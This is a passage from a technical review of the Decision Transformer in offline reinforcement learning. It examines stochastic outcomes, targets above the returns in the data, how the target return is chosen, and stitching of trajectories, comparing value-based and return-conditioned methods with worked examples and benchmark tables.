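They tested their method on the example in which the good action was rare in the data, with 1,000 samples and several success rates. It came close to the best possible result, while return conditioning and filtered cloning chose each action half the time, as the formula predicts.

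Another test used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent may slip sideways. The data came from a trained agent, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer and the new method performed similarly. With 50%, the new method did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, but the new method still learned reasonable policies.

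Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, use a learned value function more directly. They condition the transformer on the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the gamble, V is 3, the average of 5 and 1. The safe action has an advantage of 2, and the risky action has an advantage of −2 whether or not it won. The program requests an advantage close to the highest in the data for the current state.

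This brings back some of the weaknesses of value-based methods. On four walking datasets where all the reward comes at the end of the episode, ACT averaged 81.7 and the Decision Transformer 88.0. ACT was still well ahead of IQL, at 62.7, and CQL, at 13.4.

### Noisy robots

Yang and colleagues also added noise to the actions of several simulated robots, during both data collection and testing. Their method generally did better than the Decision Transformer, especially on harder tasks such as HalfCheetah and the humanoid. Gao and colleagues used a similar set-up and found that the Decision Transformer was fairly robust to the noise, although ACT did better. The performance of filtered cloning improved at first, then dropped sharply as training continued, probably because it overfitted to the luckiest episodes.

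Bhargava and colleagues added noise to the actions only during testing. With medium-expert data, they disturbed a quarter of the actions with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning all lost similar shares of their scores. With medium-replay data, they disturbed half of the actions and doubled the standard deviation to 0.5, and CQL lost less than the other two.

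This experiment measures how well a trained policy recovers when something pushes it off course. It doesn't test the error in the gamble, because the training data came from deterministic simulators, where no recorded return was due to a lucky disturbance. CQL may recover better because it can learn from individual transitions in poor trajectories, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

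Noise in the training data does not always create a gamble like this. If the noise affects all actions about equally, a high return is still evidence for the better action, as in the example with payments of 5 and 3. A robot does face such a gamble when, for instance, a reckless stride sometimes covers a lot of ground but usually ends in a fall.

### Why did the Decision Transformer do well at 2048?

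The Decision Transformer has had mixed results on the puzzle game 2048, where it seems likely to fail because a new tile appears in a random position after every move. The only reward is 1 for making a 128 tile, so the average score is a success rate. In the experiments by Paster and colleagues, the Decision Transformer averaged 0.57, compared with 0.70 for CQL and 0.81 for ESPER. But the plain Decision Transformer that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026, using the same recipe for the data, reached the 0.93 mentioned earlier.

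The reward offers a partial explanation. Every success pays exactly 1, so there is no rare jackpot to chase. The probability of earning 1 after a move is also the move's average return under the behaviour policy:

π(a | s, 1) ∝ β(a | s) × P(success | s, a)

Asking for a return of 1 therefore shifts the model towards moves that work better on average. But the behaviour policy's preferences still influence the choice, as in the case where no target worked.

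Success then depends partly on how the program picks a move from the predicted probabilities. Wang and colleagues' program always takes the most probable move. Suppose again that a good move succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but that the behaviour policy chose the good move 20% of the time. With a request for 1, the good move gets a probability of 69%. A program that samples from the probabilities succeeds 65% of the time, whereas one that takes the most probable move succeeds 90%. If Paster and colleagues sampled their moves, this could explain much of the difference. But if the behaviour policy had chosen the good move only 5% of the time, the bad move would be more probable, and a program that takes the most probable move would always choose it.

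The data may have made the task easier too. It contains 5 million timesteps from a mixture of a random agent and an expert trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If each episode came from only one of them, most episodes with a return of 1 would be the expert's. The model could then succeed by imitating the expert, which had already learned to handle the random tiles.

Neither explanation is certain. When Gao and colleagues tested 2048, the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning both learned clearly worse policies than ACT, which reached a success rate of 100%. The Decision Transformer's result therefore seems to depend heavily on the implementation or the exact data. Wang and colleagues didn't run CQL or ESPER on the game, so their 0.93 isn't evidence that the Decision Transformer is better than either.

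A simple experiment would be to run the same trained model twice, once sampling each move and once always choosing the most probable one. Training on data without the expert would test the other explanation. Testing the gamble itself would also require a game with unequal prizes, such as a large bonus that only reckless moves can win.

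## What happens when the requested return exceeds anything in the data?

Suppose the best walk in the robot's training data earned a return of 100, and the user requests 150. A return of about 100 would show that the Decision Transformer still performs well when the target exceeds anything in its data, while a return of 120 would show that it can also outperform every trajectory it learned from. Researchers have called both results extrapolation, but the second is much stronger, and most experiments support only the first.

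### Requested and achieved returns in 2021

Chen and colleagues gave trained models a wide range of target returns, on Atari games and on the medium-replay data for the walking robots, and plotted the average return the models earned. The requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In some games, such as Seaquest, the team could request more than the highest return in the dataset, and they concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

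The published scores don't establish that the model beat its best training trajectory. The usual target for Seaquest was 1,450, about five times the dataset's maximum, so the best recorded return was about 290. The model's raw score of 1,129 appears to be almost four times that, but the cloning network, which received no target, scored 969, and cloning only the top 10% of the data scored 521. An imitator is very unlikely to earn two or three times as much as the best episode it imitates. The discrepancy is larger in Qbert, where the implied maximum is 500, yet cloning scored 2,464 and CQL 14,012.

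The numbers are probably in different units. DQN agents normally learn from clipped rewards, which count any gain as 1 and any loss as −1, whereas the raw scores use the game's points. If a hit in Seaquest is worth 20 points, 290 hits come to 5,800 points, far more than the model earned. Chen and colleagues don't state the units, so their Seaquest score is evidence that a very high target did no harm, but not that the model outperformed its data.

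This problem doesn't arise in Pong because every point is already worth 1 or −1. The target return was 20, about the highest in the dataset, and the model earned 17.1.

The team also raised the target return in Qbert from 2,500, five times the dataset's maximum, to 14,000, 28 times the maximum. This had no significant effect on performance, so either the model was very stable or the target had little influence on its actions.

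### What the network does with an unfamiliar return

The formula for the return-conditioned policy is undefined for a return that never followed a given state in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the training objective also doesn't constrain the policy at returns far above those in the data. The action then depends on how the network extrapolates from lower returns.

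Part of the answer lies in the linear embedding of the return-to-go. In the Atari models, Chen and colleagues pass its output through the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. With a weight of 0.02 and no constant, the results are:

| Return-to-go | Number after tanh |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 90 | 0.95 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 |
| 14,000 | 1.00 |

With weights of this size, the later layers receive effectively the same input for a request of 2,500 as for one of 14,000, which may be why the change made no difference in Qbert. The robot models instead rescale each vector to a fixed mean and standard deviation. This has a similar effect, because the rescaled vector approaches a limit as the return-to-go grows.

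To do better than its data, the network would also need to have learned a trend, for example that longer strides earn more. Ding, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, suspect that it instead treats each return as a separate task. They trained Decision Transformers on all the medium-replay trajectories, on the best half and on the best fifth. The scores hardly changed, at 77.3, 78.5 and 77.1 on Hopper, so the model apparently learned nothing from the poorer trajectories about how to earn a high return. Those trajectories did contain useful information, since a different model by the same team, which learns to predict the returns that follow each action, scored 98.3 with them and 90.3 without them.

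### A target that becomes impossible during an episode

A target return can start within the range of the data and move outside it later. Ding and colleagues give the example of a Pong match in which the agent has already lost 19 points, making a return-to-go of 20 "almost impossible". A match ends when one player reaches 21 points (*Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning*, 2018), not 20 as they state.

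The Decision Transformer's update makes the problem worse, because each lost point raises the requested return by 1. The table is for an initial target of 20 and an agent that hasn't yet scored.

| Points lost | Return-to-go the model receives | Highest return still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 |
| 19 | 39 | 21 |

After the second lost point, the agent can no longer earn the requested return, even if it plays perfectly from then on. Every mistake therefore takes a weaker player further from the training data, just when a lower target would be more realistic.

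### Collapse at high targets, and a repair

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raised the target past the best recorded return on three Walker2d datasets. They compared the Decision Transformer with the simple feedforward network from Emmons and colleagues. On medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns, the simple network's performance dropped sharply once the target was too high, but this did not happen on the medium or medium-expert data. The Decision Transformer's performance did not drop sharply on any of the three datasets.

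To find out why the ordinary Decision Transformer remains stable when the requested return is outside the data, Nguyen and colleagues built a version that merges each state and its return-to-go into one token. This version responded strongly to its target but deteriorated quickly outside the data. They conclude that the ordinary model is stable because its attention can ignore a strange return that has its own token. Another possibility is that a very large return might outweigh the state when the two share a token. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but in both cases separate tokens protect the state information.

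Their repair has two parts. The first makes good trajectories more frequent in training, without discarding the others. The program sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + 0.01) × exp(−(best return − average return in the bin) / κ)

Here f is the bin's share of the trajectories, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. If the best return is 100 and the 90th percentile is 60, κ is 40. The exponential factor is 1 for a bin that averages 100, 0.37 for one that averages 60 and 0.14 for one that averages 20. The first factor prevents a bin with very few trajectories from dominating.

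The second part is a regulariser, an additional training penalty, for networks that can't ignore the return. It adds a random amount to the returns-to-go of the top 5% of trajectories, so that the initial value is at least the dataset's maximum. The network is still trained to predict the recorded actions, so it learns to imitate a good trajectory when the requested return is too high.

Nguyen and colleagues used the expert's return as the target on all nine walking datasets.

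| Model and data | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, average | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| Simple network, HalfCheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 |
| Decision Transformer, average | 66.7 | 71.9 |
| Decision Transformer, Hopper medium-replay | 56.4 | 76.9 |

The simple network improved most where its performance had collapsed. Nearly half of the Decision Transformer's gain came from Hopper's medium-replay data, where the spread across seeds was 20 points before the repair. The regulariser made no difference in AntMaze, where an episode earns either 0 or 1 and a user has no reason to ask for more than 1. The reweighting still raised the simple network's average success rate there from 18% to 29%.

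These results support the claim of stability. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their repaired network earned much more than the best recorded return in Qbert and Seaquest. However, they used the same kind of data and targets as Chen and colleagues, so the same doubt about units applies. In Seaquest, the repaired network's normalised score of 1.4 was below the 2.1 of plain cloning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that strong generalisation beyond the data remains an open problem.

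### Stable, or indifferent to the target?

If an unrealistic target return has little effect on a model's behaviour, a realistic one may have little effect too. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, wanted to set an agent's level of skill, for example to match a computer opponent to a human player. They ran 100 episodes per target with a Decision Transformer trained on the medium-replay data for Ant. The return-to-go ends at zero if an agent earns exactly the requested return. Here it ended far below zero for every target, so the agent earned much more than requested.

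In the first layer, most of the attention went to states and little to returns. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that replacing the returns with zeros hardly lowered the score on Hopper's medium data.

Tanaka and colleagues therefore process states and actions separately from returns, then add the returns in two steps. The first step uses attention that covers only the returns-to-go. The second scales and shifts each state or action vector using the return-to-go from the same timestep. Compared with the Decision Transformer, this reduced the average gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on the simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari.

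In 2026, Yang and Zhang tested several variants of the Decision Transformer on D4RL, running 30 episodes at each target return, with targets spaced 100 apart. They found large gaps between the target and achieved returns, and in HalfCheetah the target made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, reported a nearly perfect match for HalfCheetah. Differences in the data may explain part of this conflict, because a dataset from a single policy contains only a narrow range of returns.

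Adding a learned value function doesn't necessarily help. According to Yang and Zhang, variants that train the transformer directly towards high-value actions often earn high returns whatever return the user requests. Their Q-Align DT uses value estimates only to keep higher requests tied to better actions, and it matched its targets much better. It could also make HalfCheetah run at different requested speeds without further training.

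As the target return grows without limit, Q-Align DT provably approaches the action with the highest estimated value. An extremely high target would then mean "do as well as possible". But the proof assumes that the data covers every possible action, and the chosen action is only as good as the value estimates.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

The theorem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows a shortfall that grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the requested return. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, worked out how quickly 1/α grows as the target rises. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average:

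P(return ≥ average + c) ≤ variance / c²

Suppose the behaviour policy earns 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Target | Distance from the average | Highest possible α | Lowest possible 1/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 25% | 4 |
| 90 | 40 | 6.25% | 16 |
| 130 | 80 | 1.6% | 64 |

Yan and colleagues show that, for targets above the data, 1/α grows at least in proportion to the square of the target if returns are discrete, so its lower bound quadruples each time the target doubles. For continuous returns that meet a smoothness condition, 1/α grows at least in proportion to the target raised to the power 1.5.

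They infer that the achieved return must fall as the target rises, but this doesn't follow for every environment, because a weaker guarantee means only that the shortfall could be larger. In a deterministic environment, the theorem still guarantees no shortfall for any return that the behaviour policy sometimes earns, even if the dataset doesn't include it. For a return that the behaviour policy never earns, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

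### Actions outside the data

An agent can outperform every recorded trajectory by recombining parts of them, which the next section covers, or by taking better actions than any in the data. Two small experiments, each with a single state, tested the second way.

In the example from Yan and colleagues, the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1. The reward is (a + 1)² if a is at most 0, and 1 − 2a otherwise, so the best action is 0, which earns 1. The data contains only actions near −1, which earn about 0, and actions near 1, which earn about −1. A return-conditioned model therefore learns to output 1 for a return of −1, and −1 for a return of 0. If it extends this pattern linearly, it outputs −3 for a requested return of 1. That action is clipped to −1, the nearest allowed value, and the agent earns 0.

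Improving an action requires knowing how the return changes with the action. A value function provides this information, so near an action of 1, it shows that a slightly lower action would earn more. The Decision Transformer instead learns how the action changes with the return. Even with practice in the environment, the Online Decision Transformer did not find the best action. DDPG, a value-based method, found it both alone and when combined with the transformer.

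Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, used the reward 1 − a² and removed all actions between −0.5 and 0.5 from the data. The best action, 0, earns 1, but no action in the data earned more than 0.75. The Decision Transformer had little ability to find better actions than those in the data. Following the slope of a learned value function solved this problem, but letting a network predict the return to request did not.

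Their method, Action Gradient, leaves the trained transformer unchanged and adjusts each action during the rollout:

new action = action + η × slope of Q at that action

Suppose the transformer outputs 0.6, which earns 0.64. A perfect value function has a slope of −1.2 at that action. If the step size η is 0.1, the new action is 0.48 and earns 0.77, more than anything in the data. The program repeats the adjustment several times and uses the action with the highest estimated value.

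This is clear evidence of outperforming the data, but the improvement comes from the value function rather than a high target return. The test was also easy, because the best action lay between recorded ones and the value function only had to interpolate along a smooth curve. An action outside the recorded range would be harder to evaluate.

On the medium and medium-replay data for the three walking robots, Action Gradient raised the Decision Transformer's average score from 59.3 to 64.5, with most of the gain on Walker2d. In tests with another version of the model, larger steps usually lowered the score, as we would expect if the value estimates get worse further from the data. Lin and colleagues don't compare these scores with the best recorded trajectories, so we can't conclude that the robots outperformed their data.

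### Choosing a target

The initial target is generally higher than the maximum theoretical return, according to Wang and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a target that is too low may lead the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories, while one that is too high may take the model outside its data. For an ordinary Decision Transformer, the experiments suggest that a target somewhat too high is less risky than one too low, at least when outcomes depend little on chance. The target needs to be chosen more carefully for a network that always responds to the return. On Walker2d, Nguyen and colleagues found that the simple network did best with a target of 0.8 times the dataset's maximum return on medium data and 1.0 times on the other two datasets.

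A model can also choose the target itself. At each timestep, Ding and colleagues' method predicts the probability of each possible return from the current state. It then sets the target to the highest return that the agent has at least a probability δ of reaching or exceeding. Suppose the prediction is 5% for a return of 10, 10% for a return of 8, and 85% for lower returns. With δ = 0.1, the target is 8, because the probability of earning at least 8 is 15%. The method then favours actions that tend to earn at least that much.

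They compared this rule with two simpler ones on Walker2d, using their own model for all three.

| Rule for the target | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dataset's maximum | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| Maximum minus the rewards received | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| New choice at each timestep | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

The gain was largest on the mixed medium-replay data. The target usually started at a medium level because the robot was not yet moving, and rose once the robot reached states from which recorded trajectories had earned more.

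Ding and colleagues also present a theorem that this rule never does worse than the behaviour policy, but the gamble from the previous section is a counterexample. With δ = 0.05, the rule sets the requested return to 10, and the resulting policy always takes the risky action. Its average return is 1, compared with 3 for the behaviour policy. The rule avoids requesting returns that are absent from the data, but it doesn't distinguish high returns due to good actions from those due to luck.

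Reinformer, a 2024 variant that Lin and colleagues build on, predicts a high return for the current situation by expectile regression, as the Elastic Decision Transformer does. Lin and colleagues prefer this to a fixed target because the prediction can be both high and present in the data, and because it falls if the agent ends up in a poor state. In their comparison, Reinformer averaged 78.8 on the nine walking datasets and the Decision Transformer 73.8, though the scores come from different studies. An exact expectile can't exceed the highest recorded return, so this approach avoids impossible requests by giving up any attempt to exceed the returns in the data.

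Predicted targets can still exceed every return in the data. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network for many Atari games, samples its targets from a predicted distribution weighted towards high returns. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) shows two games in which it might request between 60 and 100, although no recorded episode earned that much. Basing the distribution on returns in the dataset raised the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, from 1.35 to 1.73. The benefit varied widely between games. The average score in Atlantis rose from 3.9 to 14.8, with a spread of almost 20, while the score in Amidar stayed at 0.08.

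For the robot log, a reasonable first target is a return that several of the best walks reached, since the single highest return may be partly due to luck. If falls carry large penalties, subtracting those negative rewards from the target can raise even this one beyond the range of the data, so a model that predicts a new target at each timestep is safer.

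## Can it combine the good parts of poor trajectories?

A well-chosen target return doesn't help much if every recorded trajectory went wrong somewhere. The data may still show how to do each part of the task well, but in different trajectories. Combining those parts into a better course of action is called stitching. Value-based methods can do this by design, but an ordinary Decision Transformer can't do it reliably.

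### A good start and a good end

Suppose every episode goes from a start S through a middle state M to the end, with two roads to choose from on each leg. On the first leg, the north road gives a reward of 4 and the south road gives 1. On the second leg, the north road gives 6 and the south road gives 0. The data contains two trajectories.

| Trajectory | From S to M | From M to the end | Return |
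|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, bad end | North, 4 | South, 0 | 4 |
| Bad start, good end | South, 1 | North, 6 | 7 |

Going north twice would earn 10, but neither trajectory does so. A value-based method finds this path by working backwards from M. Without discounting, it learns:

Q(M, north) = 6 and Q(M, south) = 0

Q(S, north) = 4 + 6 = 10

Q(S, south) = 1 + 6 = 7

Both estimates for S use the best continuation from M, whichever trajectory it came from. The good start therefore gets full credit, even though a bad end followed it.

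A return-to-go includes only the rewards that followed in the same trajectory. At S, the north road has a return-to-go of 4 and the south road has 7, so the better action has the lower return-to-go. Asking for 4 produces the first trajectory, and asking for 7 produces the second. No trajectory in the data has a return-to-go of 10 at S, and the closest value, 7, belongs to the south road. If the model did go north when asked for 10, its remaining target of 6 would match the north road at M.

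With two or more timesteps of context, a misleading history can also make the choice at M difficult. The Elastic Decision Transformer can drop that history, but dropping it doesn't correct the labels at S.

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) illustrates the same failure with a route on which each step reduces the return by 1 and a fall reduces it by 10. The only recorded trajectory with the right first step ends in a fall, so the return-to-go makes that step look bad.

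### The shortest-path demonstration

The original paper nevertheless contains an example of stitching, in the shortest-path problem described earlier. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, so the shortest path has the highest return. The model generated paths nearly as short as the best possible ones. Of these generated paths, 15.8% did not occur in any recorded walk, so it must have assembled them from parts.

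However, unlike an ordinary Decision Transformer, this model generated a new return-to-go at each node. To do so, it used the prior in favour of short paths, which Chen and colleagues left out of their other experiments. At a state like M, such a model can set a target of 6 even if the trajectory it has followed so far ended badly. Chen and colleagues also made the prior very strong by raising its weights to the tenth power, which turned a fivefold preference for a one-step path over a nine-step path into one of almost 10 million to one.

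The graph was also small. It had 20 nodes, so at most 380 directed connections between different nodes, and the walks contained up to 10,000 moves. The result shows that a return-conditioned transformer can produce new combinations when the data is dense and the target changes at every step. We can infer little from it about a model that starts with one target and only subtracts rewards from it.

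### Full coverage is not enough

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that stitching can fail even if the environment is deterministic and the data contains every action in every state. In its counterexample, the agent makes one decision in each of two states. Action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 1, so the best return is 2. The dataset has two trajectories.

| First action | Second action | Returns-to-go |
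|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Action 2 | 1, 1 |
| Action 2 | Action 1 | 1, 0 |

In the first state, both actions have a return-to-go of 1, so the trained model gives each a probability of 50%. The user then asks for a return of 2, which the data doesn't contain. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for an unfamiliar history, the model mixes its predictions for recorded histories that end in the same state. The only such history is the first state with a return-to-go of 1, so the model still chooses the wrong action half the time and earns at most 1.5 on average.

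The proof depends on this assumption. In the second state, action 2 is paired with a return-to-go of 1 and action 1 with 0. A network that applied the same pattern to the first state would choose action 2 when the user asks for a higher return, and could earn 2. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by allowing no transfer between states, arguing that the states of a typical decision process are independent. That is reasonable for an abstract list of states, but less so for a robot, because similar postures often call for similar actions.

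Their other proof makes no assumption about generalisation, but it covers only models with K = 1. The shortest version uses two problems, A and B, each with a single state and two timesteps.

| Problem | Recorded actions | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, left | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A | Right, right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | Left, right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | Right, left | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

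In both problems, the training data pair a return-to-go of 1 once with left and once with right at the first timestep. At the second, they pair 1 with left and 0 with right. A model with K = 1 therefore has the same training data for A and B, although the best first action is right in A and left in B. Whatever it learns, its return must be at least 0.5 below the best possible in one of them. A window of two timesteps removes this ambiguity because the difference between successive returns-to-go gives the reward. But the first counterexample applies at any context length, so a longer window doesn't guarantee stitching.

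### Results in mazes

Two sets of D4RL mazes, Maze2D and AntMaze, test stitching in trained networks. Gautam and colleagues collected these scores, mostly from other papers.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small | 85.7 | 31.0 | 86.7 | 42.1 |
| Maze2D, medium | 38.3 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| AntMaze, small | 54.6 | 59.2 | 74.0 | 87.1 |
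| AntMaze, small, diverse data | 45.6 | 66.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| AntMaze, medium, diverse data | 0.0 | 7.5 | 53.7 | 70.0 |

The medium AntMaze is the clearest case, where both value-based methods scored far above both forms of imitation. In the medium Maze2D, the Decision Transformer also scored far below IQL, but a lack of stitching can't be the whole reason, because plain cloning scored 38.3 and it can't select the good parts of trajectories either. The unfamiliar windows that Gautam and colleagues detected in this maze may explain some of the difference.

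The same collection lists a score of 67.3 on the medium AntMaze for the simple network from Emmons and colleagues. This is probably the version that receives a goal instead of a return, because a return-conditioned version scored only 0.2 in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*. If so, a network that is given a goal location can nearly match IQL without a value function.

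Zhou and colleagues built a maze in which half of the trajectories reach the goal by a detour and the others follow the direct route but stop partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and filtered cloning 54.0, as we would expect from methods that can't join the two kinds of trajectory. But CQL averaged only 34.8, with a spread of 25 points, so a value-based method doesn't always stitch trajectories successfully in practice.

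### Correcting the labels with Q-learning

Yamagata and colleagues' remedy, QDT, leaves the transformer as it is and corrects its training data. The program first trains CQL to estimate V(s), the return achievable from each state. It then goes through each trajectory from the end to the start and applies the rule

R̂(t−1) = r(t−1) + max(R̂(t), V(s(t)))

In the example with two roads, the first trajectory has a return-to-go of 0 at M, but a perfect V(M) is 6. Using 6 instead of 0 raises the label for going north at S from 4 to 4 + 6 = 10, while the label for going south stays at 7. The labels at M don't change, so a request for 10 now leads north at S and, with K = 1, north again at M.

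The rule takes the larger number because CQL's estimates tend to be too low. If a recorded return is lower than even a cautious estimate, it is probably lower than what the agent could achieve. But an estimate can be too cautious. With V(M) = 5, the north road's label is 9, which is still higher than the south road's 7, but with V(M) = 2 it is only 6.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid, using 100 random episodes from which they had removed one that came close to the best return. QDT averaged 42.2, CQL 40.0 and the Decision Transformer 15.9. In D4RL's mazes, QDT raised the Decision Transformer's score from 31.0 to 57.3 in the small Maze2D and from 8.2 to 13.3 in the medium one, but CQL alone scored 86.7 and 41.8. The labels evidently did not give the transformer most of what CQL had learned about the medium maze.

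QDT's published scores on the walking robots are no better than the Decision Transformer's. On the Hopper medium-replay dataset, Gao and colleagues list 38.7 ± 26.7 for QDT and 75.8 for the Decision Transformer, though the two scores come from different implementations.

### Replacing returns with advantages

ACT, Gao and colleagues' method that conditions on an action's advantage, can stitch even without finding the best continuation. Suppose it uses the average value of each state in the data. The average at M is 3, so going north from S has a value of 4 + 3 = 7 and going south has a value of 1 + 3 = 4. The average at S is 5.5.

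| Action | Return-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| North from S | 4 | 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 |
| South from S | 7 | 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 |
| North from M | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| South from M | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

The better road now has the higher label on both legs. The two actions at S only need to get the same estimate for what happens after M.

Advantages are also useful when a log consists of trajectory fragments, because the value function used to estimate them can learn from single transitions. A return-to-go isn't available in that case because it requires the rest of the trajectory. When Gao and colleagues cut trajectories into chunks, the Decision Transformer's performance dropped severely.

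On the nine walking datasets, ACT's scores average 79.6, compared with 72.2 for the team's own Decision Transformer and 76.9 for IQL. That is a clear gain over the Decision Transformer but only a small one over IQL, a value-based method without a transformer. ACT scored below the Decision Transformer in tests where all reward came at the end of the episode. For those tests, Gao and colleagues used a different advantage, the recorded return minus the state's value. By that measure, north from S gets 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 and south gets 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. This is the same order as with returns-to-go, so ACT loses the ability to stitch.

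### Changing the training itself

*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that relabelling returns or adding penalties doesn't make full use of value functions. Its method, VDT, gives more weight in training to recorded actions with a high advantage, and uses a regulariser to keep the learned policy close to the data. Many methods of this kind use exp(advantage) as the weight. With this weighting and the advantages above, the north road from S would receive about 95% of the weight and the south road 5%, so the model would learn to go north whatever label it received.

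VDT scored 60.3 on the medium Maze2D task, well above IQL's 34.9. It scored 100 on both small AntMaze tasks. On the medium AntMaze task it scored 30.0, four times the Decision Transformer's score but less than half of IQL's 70.0. Adding values therefore helps the transformer a great deal, but doesn't make it match the best value-based method on every task that needs stitching.

### Improvement with a proof

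The June 2025 paper on provable improvement examines whether return-conditioned learning can stitch trajectories together without a value function. Its method trains the policy as usual. During a rollout, it sets the target return in each state to the highest return-to-go that any trajectory in the data earned from that state, instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target.

Suppose the north road from S earned 8 instead of 4, so that the two trajectories have returns of 8 and 7. A Decision Transformer with a target of 8 goes north, which leaves a target of 0 at M, so it then goes south. The new method also goes north at S, but it sets a target of 6 at M and earns 14 in total. The paper proves that, in a deterministic environment, a policy with these targets does at least as well as one whose targets follow the usual subtraction.

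With the original rewards, though, the method sets a target of 7 at S and goes south, because the good start still has the lower label. The paper therefore adds a relabelling step, which replaces a return-to-go with the reward plus the highest label in the next state whenever that sum is larger. One pass through the data changes the label for north from 4 to 10. In a deterministic environment with H timesteps, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that the data supports. With this step, the calculation is very close to the one a value-based method performs, as the paper acknowledges.

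States rarely repeat exactly in a continuous environment, so a network has to estimate the highest return. The paper recommends quantile regression, which estimates the value that a chosen share of returns fall below. In a small maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, stitching worked with a share of 0.95 and failed with 0.85. When only 1% reached the goal, it worked with 0.99 and failed with 0.90. The right share therefore depends on how rare the useful trajectories are. If outcomes depend on chance, a high share also favours returns that came from rare luck, and the paper acknowledges that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily poor.

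The experiments used the version without relabelling passes.

| Task | Decision Transformer | With the highest recorded return | With Q-values added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking datasets, average | 74.7 | 76.4 | 84.9 |
| AntMaze, small | 59.2 | 71.4 | 97.4 |
| AntMaze, medium, diverse data | 0 | 3.4 | 48.4 |

Better target returns helped in the small maze but hardly at all in the medium one, where Q-values produced nearly all of the improvement. The proof justifies changing the target during an episode, but it doesn't remove the need for value estimates on a hard stitching task.

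### How much of the original idea is left?

QDT, ACT and VDT still train a transformer to predict recorded actions, but each first needs a value function learned by bootstrapping, which the Decision Transformer was meant to avoid. The June 2025 method needed no value function when tested without relabelling or Q-values, but it then gained only about 3 points in the medium AntMaze.

The transformer itself still seems to help. With the same rule for requests, a simple feedforward network in the June 2025 paper averaged 66.9 over the walking datasets, about ten points below the transformer. Tuning may explain part of this gap, since the simple network scored at most 58.2 with fixed targets, whereas Emmons and colleagues had reached 71.7.

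Bringing values back also has a drawback. During bootstrapping, a network has to fit a series of intermediate targets calculated from its own estimates, and it may be unable to represent them even if it can represent the final answer. Bellman completeness is the condition that the network can always represent these targets. Zhou and colleagues construct deterministic problems in which a two-layer Q-network must grow in proportion to the number of states to meet this condition. For the same problems, a return-conditioned policy needs only 16 hidden units, however many states there are, provided the data includes optimal trajectories.

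They therefore stitch the data instead. They train a simulator of the environment and a model of the behaviour policy, then run the policy model in the simulator. They keep the simulated trajectories whose predicted return exceeds the best in the dataset, and train a return-conditioned network on those. Every step is supervised learning. In their maze, this raised the average return to 91.5, while the best recorded return was 71.8.

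They also tested three robot-arm tasks in which each recorded trajectory covers only one of two phases, such as picking up an object or placing it in a tray.

| Task | Stitched data | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Closed drawer | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
| Blocked drawer | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

Only the second phase earns a reward, so no trajectory that begins with the first phase has a return above 0. The Decision Transformer fails because it is conditioned on a return of 1 from the start of the first phase, a combination absent from its training data. Cloning does not use returns, so it can finish the first phase and continue with the second.

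The approach depends heavily on the simulator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their transformer simulator with simpler networks, the success rate at picking and placing fell from 48% to zero. They leave open how to handle stochastic environments, where a simulated trajectory can also get a high return by luck.

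## Do more data, more tasks or practice in the environment take it further?

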